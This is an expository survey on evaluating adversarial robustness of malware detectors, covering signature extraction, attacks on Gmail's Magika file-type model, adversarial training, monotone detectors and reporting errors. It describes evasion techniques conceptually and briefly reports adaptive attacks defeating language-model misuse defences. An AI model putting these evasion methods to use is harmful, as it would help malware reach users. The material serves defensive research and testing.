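The measured robustness is an upper bound because no attacker targeted the dynamic stage or queried the full pipeline. Attacks on the dynamic stage could also change how the configurations compare. The standard configuration relies most on that stage, so its robustness may fall the most. Ponte and colleagues argue that leaving out these stronger attacks strengthens their comparison, because a better attacker would do at least as well against each configuration, but such an attacker need not gain equally against each. The study also left out files that the emulator couldn't process, although a product must give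 a verdict on those too.

### Measuring how secret a signature is

If signatures stop three times as many attacks while they are secret, a tester needs to know how hard they are to discover. Even if the signature database is hidden, each verdict reveals something about its contents. *From Malware Signatures to Anti-Virus Assisted Attacks* (2016) had already derived signatures from virus scanners without taking the software apart, and studied four commercial products.

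*Signature Knowledge Shielding* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures secrecy as the number of queries an attacker needs to locate the part of a file that a signature depends on. The attacker repeatedly changes a detected file and notes which changes switch the verdict. In 97.39% of the ClamAV cases that researchers could check, AVHunter, an earlier attack of this kind, found bytes that overlapped with those the signature matched.

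The proposed defence adds extra signatures that approximately match blocks of a malicious file. The scanner flags a file if either an original or an extra signature matches, so it keeps all its existing detections. The verdict switches at many places unrelated to the original signature, and the attacker can't easily tell which ones matter. In tests on ClamAV, the defence raised the attacker's average number of queries by up to 282.57 times. It wrongly flagged an additional 0.0891% of benign files and increased scanning time by 0.67% on a graphics processor.

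How much protection this multiplier gives depends on how fast the attacker can query. Suppose locating a signature takes 1,000 queries without the defence, and each query takes 0.029 seconds, the time per file measured for SLIFER's signatures. An attacker running the scanner on their own computer would need 29 seconds without the defence and about 2.3 hours with it, which is only a delay. On a remote service that allows 1,000 queries a day, the same search would take one day without the defence and more than nine months with it.

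Some attackers also do not need to locate signatures. An attacker who wants to avoid adding suspicious content only needs to know whether the scanner flags that content, not which bytes caused the alarm. The query count therefore measures how hard signatures are to extract, which is slightly different from the secrecy that mattered in the OBELISK tests.

### Gmail and its file-type model

A component that doesn't detect malware can still weaken a pipeline. Gmail first checks attachments against signatures. It then identifies each file's type, using several methods including Google's neural network Magika, and sends the file to a suitable scanner. *Magika* (2024), the paper that introduced the network, explains that files carry no trustworthy label of their format, and that a single space can make tools based on fixed patterns fail. If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for another file type,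 the PDF scanner may never examine it, so testing that scanner alone would make Gmail look safer than it is.

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* tested this weakness in 2025. It was realistic to assume that an attacker had full knowledge of the model, because Google had published Magika and Gmail was using it with the same weights. The researchers, most of whom worked at Google, suspected this and found evidence for it by sending files through Gmail and comparing its behaviour with that of the public version. An outsider could therefore have prepared an attack on their own copy.

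Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. In a test on 1,130 files of 113 types, changing five bytes was enough to make it misidentify 90% of them, though those changes could break the file. When the researchers changed only bytes that the format allows to vary, 13 changes were enough for 90% of files across seven common formats, and with more changes the attack always worked.

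These percentages measure how often Magika made mistakes, not how often malware got through Gmail. For the end-to-end test, the researchers chose a malicious PDF that popular antivirus scanners didn't detect, so that signatures would not stop it. They removed its file extension, because Gmail appeared to send anything ending in ".pdf" straight to the PDF scanner, and altered the file to mislead older file-type tools. Gmail then delivered it to another account they controlled. The test shows that malware could get through the whole pipeline, but not how often it would. A recipient might have trouble opening a file without an extension, although this one opened correctly on a version of Linux.

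### Hiding Gmail's version of the model

The researchers next looked for a way to keep Magika public while making Gmail's version harder to attack. The attacker would know the design and training method and could collect similar data, but would not have the weights or any secret settings.

Retraining the model from a different random starting point helped against an attacker with only one substitute model. The retrained version misclassified 35% of files prepared on that substitute with ten changed bytes. Preparing files against several substitutes at once raised the success rate considerably, and using different model designs didn't prevent this. Changing which parts of a file the model reads made the attack harder, but an attacker with up to 4,096 substitutes still succeeded more than 90% of the time. An attacker who first sent probe files to work out which parts the model read needed fewer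 substitutes.

Adversarial training had a more obvious drawback, which was lower accuracy on ordinary files. Training against changes of up to ten bytes reduced accuracy from 99% to 97%, and training against up to 15 reduced it to below 90%. Attacks that changed more bytes than the training had allowed for still succeeded almost every time. The researchers also trained the public model so that its gradients would differ from those of the private one, but an attacker could regain much of the lost success rate by training more substitute models in the same way.

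The chosen defence scrambles the bytes with a secret key before the model reads them, using one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally applies at least ten. One round spreads a small change across several bytes but leaves enough structure for the model to recognise file types. More rounds reduced accuracy sharply. The attacker can train substitute models with other keys, but changes that mislead those models are less likely to mislead the real one.

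| Gmail's version of Magika | What the attacker has | Bytes changed | Files misidentified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the public model | The model itself | 5 | 90% |
| Retrained from a different starting point | One substitute | 10 | 35% |
| Scrambled input with a secret key | 512 substitutes with other keys | 50 | 20% |

Scrambling added less than a microsecond per file, and Google deployed the defence in Gmail. The public model has also changed since then. It now recognises more than 200 file types, up from about 100, according to Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025).

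The key is a smaller secret than a whole model, but replacing it after a leak would presumably require retraining the model on bytes scrambled with the new key. An attacker who obtained the key and weights could still succeed, as could one with a very large query budget. Even random changes can mislead the defended model if there are enough of them. The researchers measured how often Magika misidentified files, so the defence's effect on how much malware gets through Gmail is unknown.

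## Whether protection against one attack carries over to another

Adversarial training, which Google's researchers tried on Magika, adds attacked files to the training data. The detector learns from examples of particular attacks, so it may learn to recognise only those attacks. To find out how far the protection extends, a tester has to train a detector against one attack and test it with another.

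### A PDF detector trained for the wrong attack

PDFrate was an online service that used 1,000 decision trees to score PDF files. A file's score was the share of trees that voted "malicious". In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014), Šrndić and Laskov attacked the live service with altered versions of 100 malicious PDFs, 97 of which had originally scored 100%.

PDFrate's model used 202 features, such as the number of fonts and the length of the author's name, and its developers had described 135 of them. The attackers could change 68, including 33 that they could increase but not decrease. They added content that PDFrate read but PDF viewers ignored, then confirmed with a separate analysis service that the files were still malicious.

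In all four attack scenarios, the attacker knew the features (F). The scenarios differed in whether the attacker also had the training data (T) and knew the classifier (C).

| Scenario | Training data | Surrogate model | Median score after the best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | Collected by the attacker | Different type from PDFrate | 34% |
| FC | Collected by the attacker | Same type | 37% |
| FT | PDFrate's own | Different type | 29% |
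| FTC | PDFrate's own | Same type | 28% |

The attacker did worse in FC than in F, despite also knowing the classifier, because the researchers used different attacks. In F and FT they used a gradient attack, which doesn't work on decision trees. In FC and FTC they used only mimicry, which copies the changeable features of a benign file. An attacker in FC could also have trained the type of surrogate used in F and done at least as well as in F. The small gap between F and FTC suggests that knowing the features gave the attacker most of the advantage.

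PDFrate's developers proposed a form of adversarial training that Šrndić and Laskov call vaccination. The developers expected attackers to replace a file's most informative features with random values typical of benign files, so they altered some of the malicious training examples in the same way. Šrndić and Laskov rebuilt this defence on their own copy of the detector. It worked well against the expected attack, but detection accuracy fell below 10% against their mimicry attack. Training on mimicry examples restored the protection.

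The developers had also prepared for an attack that hardly worked in practice. The attack greatly reduced the detector's performance when the researchers changed feature vectors, but had little effect when they altered real PDFs. In the PDFs, they could change only five of the ten most important features, and each change affected other features too.

### Training against the worst change

Later methods search for a new attack at each step of training instead of using a fixed set of attacked files. Li, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Enhancing Robustness of Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware Samples*, describe a version that chooses the detector's parameters θ to minimise the average, over all training files, of

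L(f(x), y) + max L(f(x + δ), y), over all δ no larger than ε

Here x is a file's feature vector, y is its correct label, and δ is a change to the vector. The loss L measures how wrong the detector's score is. The first term keeps the detector accurate on unaltered files, and the second trains it on the most damaging change within the limit ε.

Li and colleagues reason that a detector trained against the best possible attack should also withstand weaker ones, including attacks prepared on a surrogate model. This applies only to changes within a size limit, ε, and in practice a search may miss the most damaging change. Malware attackers, however, are restricted mainly in the kind of change they can make, rather than in its size.

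The usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It changes the vector in small steps, each in a direction that increases the loss, and pulls the vector back if it goes beyond ε. PGD is fast, but many of the vectors it produces don't correspond to any working program.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether unrealistic examples, which are quick to generate, can protect a detector against realistic attacks. In their malware tests, PGD took 0.002 seconds per unrealistic example, while AIMED, an attack that edits real Windows files, took 45.3 seconds per example. At those speeds, generating 10,000 examples one after another would take 20 seconds with PGD and more than five days with AIMED.

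They ran the same comparison on text and on network traffic from botnets, which are groups of hijacked computers. The table shows the share of examples from realistic attacks that each model classified correctly.

| Data | No adversarial training | Trained on cheap examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic (Neris) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
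| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |

For botnets, training the detector on adversarial examples that take little compute to generate fully protected it against the realistic attack, although none of the examples satisfied the rules that real traffic must follow. The benefit was much smaller for text, where the low-compute attack misspelled words and the realistic one replaced them with synonyms. Using four times as many misspelled examples did not make up the difference. For malware, training on low-compute examples failed to protect the detector against AIMED, a realistic attack.

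Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute the difference to how far and in what direction each attack moves an example. For botnets, the unrealistic attacks moved examples in nearly the same direction as the realistic ones. For malware, the directions differed, and the unrealistic attacks moved the files a much shorter distance. Direction seems to matter more than distance, because on the Neris data the realistic attack moved examples about four times as far as PGD, yet training against PGD still gave full protection.

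Training on one realistic attack could protect against another. A film-review model trained on one synonym attack correctly classified 27.5% of the examples from a second synonym attack, up from 12.2% without adversarial training.

### Training detectors that read raw bytes

Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, also found that training on some attacks could improve resistance to others. Their detectors read the bytes of Windows programs directly. The attacks they studied included replacing instructions with equivalent ones and moving blocks of instructions elsewhere in the file.

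CPS-VO's *Securing Safety-Critical Machine Learning Algorithms* (2023), a progress report on the project, gives further results. Data augmentation, which adds varied copies of the training files, did not stop the strongest attacks, but examples from a general gradient-guided method helped. In most cases, the researchers could also make a detector more resistant to an attack by training it on a lower-effort version of that attack. In the best result, one attack's success rate fell from 90% to 5%.

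That is useful if a full attack on every training file would take too long, but the protection is against the same attack. The 5% is also the best case, so it doesn't show how much resistance to expect against an unfamiliar attack.

Comparing many adversarially trained detectors also takes a lot of computing. In *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*, Lucas, Lin and colleagues (2024) developed proxy measures of robustness that identified the most robust detector in a group using about 20% to 50% of the computation otherwise needed.

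### Two attacks on a detector that adapts each month

In April 2026, *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* tested whether protection against one attack carried over to another, in both directions. Its detector, AdvDA, converts each Windows file into an image and classifies it with a neural network. To keep up with changing malware, the researchers retrained it on labelled files from spring 2024 and 500 labelled files from a later month. They then tested it on malware from the month after that, and repeated this for five months.

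One attacker had full access to the model and used PGD to change every pixel slightly. The other used MalGuise, the score-guided attack on Windows programs described earlier, which edits code without changing what it does. The researchers trained versions of the detector against each attack. The table shows averages over the five months and three false positive rates (0.5%, 1% and 2%). A PGD attack of size 8 changes each pixel by at most 8 out of 255 brightness levels.

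| Adversarial training | Evasion by PGD, size 8 | Evasion by MalGuise | Unaltered malware detected | Hours per monthly update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 |
| PGD, size 2 | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 |
| PGD, size 8 | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 0.90 |
| MalGuise, newer malware only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
| MalGuise, older and newer malware | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 |

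Robustness to one attack did not reliably protect the detector against the other. Training on MalGuise left it completely vulnerable to PGD. Across six versions of the detector trained on PGD, MalGuise's average evasion rate ranged from 10.2% to 15.0%. The rate for the detector without adversarial training was in the middle of that range, and the differences were small compared with the variation between months.

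Protection did not even carry over to a stronger form of the same attack. The classifier trained on PGD attacks of size 2 missed 3.2% of malware attacked at that size, but 75.9% at size 8.

The PGD attacker changed images rather than programs, so its 100% evasion rate does not mean that working malware got past the detector. MalGuise altered programs, but it was fairly weak against AdvDA to begin with, although it succeeded more than 90% of the time against MalConv. The researchers think AdvDA's image network largely ignores small, local changes.

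To compare all versions on the same files, the researchers attacked only malware that every version already detected. One version detected less than a third of unaltered malware, so the test files were probably among the easiest to recognise. Malware closer to the detection threshold might evade the detectors more often.

One version of the classifier was trained on MalGuise-altered copies of both older and newer malware. It did about two percentage points better against the attack than the version trained only on newer altered malware, but its detection rate was less than half as high. The altered copies had replaced the original malware in training. Adversarial training usually keeps both, which might have lowered the detection rate less.

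The researchers suggest running a PGD-trained model and a MalGuise-trained model side by side and flagging a file if either flags it, but they have not tested this. Like veto voting, it would probably raise more false alarms.

In these studies, protection carried over best between attacks that changed examples in similar ways. But a detector trained against one method can still fail against that same method. McFadden and colleagues trained detectors on malware with transplanted code, and most such attacks still succeeded once the attacker had new code fragments.

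### Scores that cannot fall

A monotone model's score never falls when a feature increases. This guarantees protection against any attack that only increases features, including attacks that nobody has tried. In a weighted sum such as Drebin's, monotonicity means that no weight may be negative.

In this invented example, a detector has three features and a constant b of −0.5. It flags an app that scores zero or more.

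| Feature | Ordinary model | Monotone model |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for permission to send text messages | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Reads the phone's identity number | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Contains a common advertising library | −1.5 | 0 |

Malware with the first two features scores 1.3 in both models. If the attacker adds the advertising library, the ordinary model's score falls to −0.2 and the malware passes. The monotone model's score stays at 1.3, and even an attacker who knows every weight can't lower it by adding features, however many they add.

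The monotone model raises a false alarm on a genuine messaging app that has all three features. It scores the app 1.3, while the ordinary model scores it −0.2 and correctly labels it benign. Raising the threshold above 1.3 would prevent the false alarm but also let the malware through.

The guarantee doesn't cover hiding features. Malware whose only suspicious feature is reading the identity number scores 0.1. If the attacker hides the call that reads it, the score falls to −0.5 and the classifier labels the malware benign.

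### Monotone features and ERDALT

A monotone model also needs suitable features. Gimenez and colleagues prove that a detector is robust against a set of transformations if those transformations can never lower a feature and the model is monotone, meaning its score never falls when a feature rises. They also prove that any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone model on suitably processed features. It is hard to find features that an attacker cannot lower but that still separate malware from benign files.

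They first hand-picked 40 features whose values are hard to reduce without the source code, including the number of sections and imported functions.

ERDALT, their other approach, learns how to process existing features from examples of attacks. When an attacker can swap two equivalent Windows calls, as in the earlier example, neither count is safe on its own, but their sum stays the same. ERDALT looks for such combinations with a linear layer, A, whose outputs are weighted sums of the original features. If δ is the change an attack makes to the feature vector, training pushes every output of A(δ) to be zero or more. For two changes in a row,

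A(x + δ₁ + δ₂) = A(x) + A(δ₁) + A(δ₂) ≥ A(x)

A monotone neural network then computes the score from these outputs, so neither change can lower it.

This becomes a guarantee only if the training covers every change the attacker can make and those changes can affect the features in only a finite number of ways. Real attacks may not meet either condition, and Gimenez and colleagues describe ERDALT as only empirically robust.

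They ran eight attacks on 200 malicious Windows files, limiting each attack to 60 seconds. AUC measures how well the scores separate malware from benign files. The last column shows the share of malware still detected after every attack.

| Detector | Features | AUC | Withstood every attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | EMBER | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotone neural network | EMBER | 87.4% | 71.5% |
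| ERDALT | EMBER, combined by the linear layer | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| Boosted trees | EMBER, without features that attacks had lowered | 93.8% | 100% |
| Boosted trees | 40 chosen by hand | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 40 chosen by hand | 76.2% | 100% |

Making the neural network monotone without changing its features made it less robust, because attackers can lower the values of many EMBER features. Boosted trees are decision trees trained one after another, each correcting errors in the earlier ones. With the hand-picked features, the monotone boosted trees have a guarantee against attackers who can only raise feature values, but their AUC fell by 16 points. As with Sec-SVM, detection at the threshold in use may have fallen by more.

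ERDALT did better than the plain neural network on both measures, but boosted trees did better still after the researchers removed every feature whose value an example attack had lowered. Adversarially trained trees reached an AUC of 97.6% and stopped about 95% of attacks.

The defences were trained on 1,033 attacked files, and all the attacks came from one toolkit, so the results are little evidence of how the defences would do against new kinds of attack. Only the detector that combines monotone features with a monotone model has a guarantee that extends beyond the attacks in the test.

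### A cheaper guarantee for Android

*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, November 2026) presented MalSets, an Android malware detector with a guarantee against attacks that add strings to an app. It treats an app as a set of strings, an approach known as multiple-instance learning. A text model converts each string into numbers, and a small neural network turns these into 200 values. For each of the 200 positions, MalSets keeps the largest value across all strings, then adds up these values using weights that cannot be negative.

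Suppose there are only two positions. A suspicious string gives (0.9, 0.1) and an advertising library gives (0.2, 0.4). Together they give (0.9, 0.4). Adding the library raises the second value and leaves the first unchanged, so the final score can't fall.

Only the last step needs the restriction on weights, because taking the largest value already prevents additions from lowering the inputs to that step. In an ordinary neural network, restricting only the last step is not enough. The white-box attacker still evaded DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses Drebin's features, every time after the researchers restricted its last step this way.

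MalSets can also use strings that never appeared in training, which made up 85% of the distinct strings in the test period. The other detectors used a fixed list of 10,000 strings, which covered about 27% of the strings in a typical app. With so few features, many malicious apps have features that are a subset of some benign app's, and a monotone model must score that benign app at least as high as the malicious one. Herzog and colleagues found this problem for 32% of malware with the fixed list and 3% with all strings.

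Tests of the detectors used five attackers, ranging from one who added random code fragments to one who knew the whole model. Each could add up to 100 fragments from benign apps. None made MalSets miss malware it had previously detected, a result that is mathematically guaranteed when attackers can only add to an app. The tests used the fragments' calculated effects, without building or running the altered apps.

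Restricting the design's weights to obtain the guarantee lowered F1, which reflects both missed malware and false alarms, from 48.1% to 38.4%, a loss of about a fifth. Boosted trees lost 37% of their F1 when made monotone, and DeepDrebin lost 65%.

### When attacked files enter retraining

The same study tested detectors that learn from attacked files while in use. The researchers trained each detector on apps from 2021 and updated it monthly from January 2022, using correct labels for the 400 apps it was least certain about. They report results from July 2022 to December 2024. The attacker in the table had full knowledge of each model.

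| Detector | F1 without an attack | Attacked files kept out of retraining | Attacked files enter retraining | Attacker also avoids being selected for labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Drebin | 30.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepDrebin | 37.5% | 0.0% | 17.4% | 17.7% |
| DRMD | 43.6% | 0.0% | 32.3% | 34.1% |
| MalSets design without the restriction | 48.1% | 2.3% | 36.7% | 30.3% |
| MalSets | 38.4% | 38.4% | 38.4% | 38.4% |

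In the fourth column, the attacker stops as soon as the detector classifies an app as benign. The detector is still uncertain about many of these apps, so the monthly update selects them for labelling. In effect, this is adversarial training against the current attack. It reduced the evasion rate against DRMD from 100% to 26%, but did not reduce it for ordinary Drebin.

In the last column, the attacker keeps adding fragments until the detector is confident enough that it should not request a label. This attack weakened the unrestricted version of MalSets but not DRMD, whose evasion rate fell slightly further to 20.7%.

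Without an attack, the unrestricted version scores almost ten points higher than MalSets. Under a sustained attack, retraining brings it to within two points in one test and about eight in the other. But if it hasn't yet learned from the attack, its F1 is 2.3%. A vendor who chooses it relies on malware being labelled promptly and correctly, which may not happen with altered malware.

MalSets has exactly the same F1 in every column. The attack searches for fragments that lower the score, and none do, so it may have left the malware unchanged. If so, the test doesn't show how MalSets would be affected by retraining on apps that an attacker had filled with benign code even though it didn't lower the score.

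The guarantee also covers only one trained model at a time. Retraining changes the weights, so the next month's model may give the same malware a lower score. Attackers could try to cause this by adding suspicious features to harmless apps that enter the training data. Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that monotonicity doesn't prevent such poisoning.

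## Finding mistakes in a test and reporting its results

MalSets has a mathematical reason for withstanding attacks that only add content. Most defences have no such reason, so a high detection rate under attack may just mean that the attack was poor. Other mistakes make a defence look weaker than it is.

| Mistake | How the defence looks | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| The attack ignores part of the defence | Too strong | Altered files pass the undefended model but not the defended one |
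| Misleading gradients | Too strong | A transfer or query attack beats the perfect-knowledge attack |
| The search stops too early | Too strong | Doubling the number of steps gets more files through |
| The attack program loses its successes | Too strong | The attack often fails on a model known to be weak |
| One defence faces a smaller query budget | Too strong beside the others | Its evasion rate is still rising when the queries run out |
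| One defence has a lower threshold | Too strong beside the others | It flags more benign files |
| Altered files no longer work | Too weak | They behave differently from the originals |
| Files missed before the attack count as evasions | Too weak | The same files pass unaltered |
| Only files that fooled the surrogate are counted | Too weak | The rate covers fewer files than the attacker altered |

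### Attacks that ignore the defence

In their 2019 guidance, Carlini, Athalye and others advise testers to ask what attack could defeat the defence, and then to try it. They argue that running an existing attack on its default settings isn't enough, because its developers tuned it against other models.

Testing a defence with an attack that ignores part of it can make the defence look much stronger than it is. The Android defence PAD-SMA uses two neural networks, one to label the app and another to flag feature vectors that look tampered with. Malware gets through only if it evades both. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025) attacked PAD-SMA with full knowledge of the first network. When the attack ignored the second network, 3.32% of the malware got through, compared with 94.56% when it targeted both.

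In simplified form, the adapted attack looks for the altered vector x′ that minimises

m(x′) + C × max(0, g(x′) − τ)

where m is the malware score from the first network, g is the tampering score from the second, and τ is the threshold above which the second network flags the app. The attack adjusts the weight C until it finds a vector that fools both. With C at zero, it ignores the second network.

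Earlier tests of PAD-SMA used 15 gradient-based attacks, none of which succeeded more than 16.55% of the time. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi blame these low rates on weak searches and settings not tuned to the defence. In their own tests, even PGD, a standard attack, succeeded 79.90% of the time, so much of the gap seems to come from running known methods more carefully. But they changed only feature vectors, and the 94.56% success rate is for attacks with no limit on the number of changes. With at most ten changes, the rate was 36.34%.

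Trying an adaptive attack doesn't guarantee a good test. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no defences faced adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues still got past all 13 of the recent defences they examined, most of which had passed such tests. The developers had often reused an attack adapted to an earlier defence. The successful attacks were usually simpler than the ones they replaced, but no single method worked on all 13, and the researchers concluded that nobody can automate the work of adapting an attack to a defence.

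The problem has persisted in other fields. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 defences meant to stop people from misusing language models. Most of the defences had stopped nearly all attacks in their original tests, but attackers who adapted their methods and searched extensively succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Those percentages don't apply to malware detectors, but a real attacker can likewise study a detector's defence after its developers have finished testing it.

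An adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence, should do at least as well as one designed without it. If it does worse, the tester should suspect a flaw in the attack before crediting the defence. The adaptive attack on MalProtect sometimes did worse than the ordinary one, so it may be flawed.

### Misleading gradients

Many perfect-knowledge attacks follow the gradients of the detector's score. If a detector rounds its score to the nearest tenth, most small changes leave the score unchanged, so the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. The evasive files still exist, and an attacker who trains a surrogate without the rounding can find some of them and try them on the real detector.

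Athalye and colleagues call such gradients obfuscated and describe three causes. Steps like rounding can make gradients zero or undefined, random choices can change them from one run to the next, and very long chains of calculation can make them vanish or explode. An attacker can often work around rounding by keeping the real step when computing the score but substituting a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. They can often work around random choices by averaging the gradient over many runs.

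*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) describes a defence that trained an image classifier to produce outputs so extreme that computers could no longer calculate usable gradients. Under the original attack, the classifier was correct on 95% of images. When the researchers instead took the gradients from the values just before the classifier's final step, the attack reduced this to 1%.

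The clearest warning sign is a perfect-knowledge attack that does worse than a transfer or query attack on the same files with the same permitted changes. An attacker who has the model could run those attacks too, so the result overstates the defence's strength, though the comparison doesn't show why the perfect-knowledge attack failed. In Jafari and Shameli-Sendi's tests of an adversarially trained Android detector, one version of PGD succeeded 32.76% of the time, while mimicry, which uses no gradients, succeeded 83.09% of the time. Three other gradient attacks exceeded 90%, so the gradients were usable and that version of PGD was a poor choice.

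Comparing only the totals can miss the problem, because a gradient attack that gets 70 files through may still fail on 20 of the 60 that a transfer attack gets through. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking whether those 20 files have anything in common.

Another common check is to remove all limits on the size of the change, since any attack should then succeed every time. For malware, this check is valid only if the tester also lifts the restrictions on which features can change. An attacker who can set every feature can copy a benign app's feature vector and must succeed, but one who can only add features may never get past a detector like MalSets.

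### Searches that stop early or lose their results

Pintor and colleagues devised six automatic checks for failed attacks. One of them measures whether the search was still making progress when it stopped:

D = improvement over the last 10 steps / total improvement

They treat a search as unfinished if D is 1% or more. If an attack has lowered its loss by 4 in total and by 0.2 in the last ten steps, D is 5% and the attack needs more time. In one of their cases, an image defence had a reported accuracy of 48% under a ten-step attack. With 100 steps, accuracy fell to zero. An attacker who sees only labels can't measure progress this way, but the tester can plot the evasion rate against the number of queries and see whether the curve has flattened.

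An attack program sometimes finds an input that fools the model but doesn't return it. Pintor and colleagues found that the versions of PGD in four popular attack libraries returned the last input they tried, even if an earlier one had fooled the model. Returning the best input found during the search fixes this.

Rounding can also turn a successful attack into a failed one when the detector uses yes-or-no features, as Drebin does. Gradient attacks produce fractions, which the tester has to round to 0 or 1. Suppose an attack raises ten features from 0 to 0.4 and the detector labels the result benign. Rounding at 0.5 returns all ten to 0, which restores the original malware. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi instead apply the largest changes first, one at a time, until the detector labels the sample benign. With this rounding, one attack evaded an undefended network every time. With the next best rounding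 method, the same attack succeeded only 49.45% of the time, so the undefended network seemed to stop about half of the attacks.

Running the attack on a model known to be weak can expose such faults. When MalGuise evaded the AdvDA detector only 13% of the time, *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* tested the same program on MalConv and found a success rate of over 90%, as MalGuise's developers had reported. This result makes a programming error unlikely, though MalGuise may still be badly suited to AdvDA. Pintor and colleagues warn that passing all their checks doesn't prove a defence robust, just as software that passes its tests can still have bugs.

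### Budgets and thresholds that differ

Evasion rates aren't comparable if one defence faces 50 queries per file and another faces 500. Even with equal query limits, attackers may test different numbers of candidate files. Against a defence that answers at random, an attacker may submit each candidate ten times to learn how often it passes, so 500 queries cover 50 candidates, compared with 500 against a fixed model. The repeated queries are a real burden on the attacker and belong in the test, but a second run with 5,000 queries would show whether the randomness stops the attack or only slows it. Carlini and colleagues also suggest first running the attack with the random choice held constant. If the attack fails even then, it probably has a fault.

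The number of permitted changes can also reverse the ranking of two detectors. With at most ten changes, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi's attack evaded PAD-SMA 36.34% of the time and the adversarially trained detector 23.32% of the time. With no limit, it evaded PAD-SMA slightly less often than the adversarially trained detector, 94.56% against 96.62%. A single average over all limits, like the measure S used to tune Sec-SVM, would hide this reversal.

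Another weakness of these comparisons is that the detectors had different false positive rates. The undefended network wrongly flagged 3.13% of benign apps, the adversarially trained one 9.61% and PAD-SMA 10.43%. Some of the defended detectors' apparent robustness may come from flagging more apps of every kind. To avoid this, the tester can set each detector's threshold to give the same false positive rate on one set of benign files, then report the rate on a separate set, where it may be higher.

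### Files that no longer work

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Measuring Vulnerabilities of Malware Detectors with Explainability-Guided Evasion Attacks* that changing a single byte can break a program. *DMLDroid* (2025) describes a reasonable check for Android. The researchers installed each altered app in an emulator, used the Monkey tool to send it random taps and other input, and compared its behaviour log with the original app's.

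Two runs of the same app can produce different logs, so the tester should run the original twice to see how much variation is normal. If the harmful function never started in either the original or the modified app, matching logs are weak evidence that the modified app is still harmful. The tester therefore has to confirm that the original did something harmful under the same conditions.

If there is time to check only a sample of files, it should come from those that evaded the detector, because they are counted as successful attacks. Rashid and Such describe their own check, which only undid forbidden changes to feature vectors, as a lower bound. Files that crash one stage of a pipeline should be counted separately, because the labelling rule can turn them all into detections or all into evasions.

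### What an evasion rate counts

The attack had a 3.32% success rate against PAD-SMA. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi also scored it in a mode that sets flagged apps aside for further analysis and leaves them out of the count. This excluded 96.68% of the apps, and all the rest had evaded detection, so the success rate was 100%.

Transfer attacks give rise to a similar ambiguity. Suppose a detector catches 200 of 250 malicious files, and an attacker alters those 200. Forty of the altered files fool the surrogate, and 36 of those also fool the detector. The evasion rate is

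36 / 40 = 90%

or

36 / 200 = 18%

The 90% measures how often successes on the surrogate also succeed on the detector, while the 18% measures the share of the malware that the attacker gets past the detector. Rashid and Such use the first kind of rate in their tests of moving target defences, including the 96.3% peak on DREBIN. Their black-box attacker trained new surrogates for each defence, so the number of files in the denominator could differ between defences.

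Files that would have evaded detection without being altered can inflate the count of successful evasions. In an example from Sun and colleagues, 39 of 67 antivirus products flagged an Android app before they altered it, and 33 flagged it afterwards. If the same 67 products scanned it both times, 34 missed the altered version, but the alteration accounts for a net change of only six.

The worst case over several attacks comes from pooling them file by file, as described earlier. Suppose a query attack gets 54 of the same 200 files past the detector, including 24 that the transfer attack also got through. The total is

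36 + 54 − 24 = 66 files, or 33%

Averaging the two rates, 18% and 27%, would give 22.5%, which doesn't describe any attacker. A reader can't work out the 33% from the two rates alone, because the true figure could be anything from 27%, if every file that evaded detection in the transfer attack also did so in the query attack, to 45%, if no file evaded detection in both. For a defence that randomises its answers, the tester also needs the repeat evasion rate, since a file that passed once may not pass again.

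Even a correct evasion rate can mislead when the detectors being compared catch different amounts of malware before the attack. Suppose a second detector catches only 100 of the 250 files, and 10 of those evade it after the attack. Its evasion rate is 10%, compared with 33% for the first detector. But it now catches only 90 of the 250 files (36%), while the first detector still catches 134 (53.6%). Dividing by all the malware files, instead of only those caught before the attack, avoids this problem.

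Attacking only malware that every detector had caught, as in the AdvDA tests, means that every detector's evasion rate is calculated over the same files, but it can leave few files to test. The AdvDA tests had between 54 and 541, depending on the month and the false positive rate. Even if none of 54 files evaded a detector, its true evasion rate could still be about 5%.

### A table for the results

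A results table needs one row for each attacker in the grid described earlier. This invented row continues the example. The attacker in this row can use both the transfer attack and the query attack, so it gives the worst case over the two.

| Attacker | Components known | Allowed changes | Feedback | Budget | Adaptation | Valid files | Detected at 1% false positives | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
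| Query attacker | Features, algorithm and defence, but not training data or parameters | Add code from benign apps, remove nothing | Label only | 20 queries per file, 4,000 in total | Surrogate includes the defence | 66 of the 74 that passed | 53.6% (134 of 250), down from 80% | 47% to 60% |

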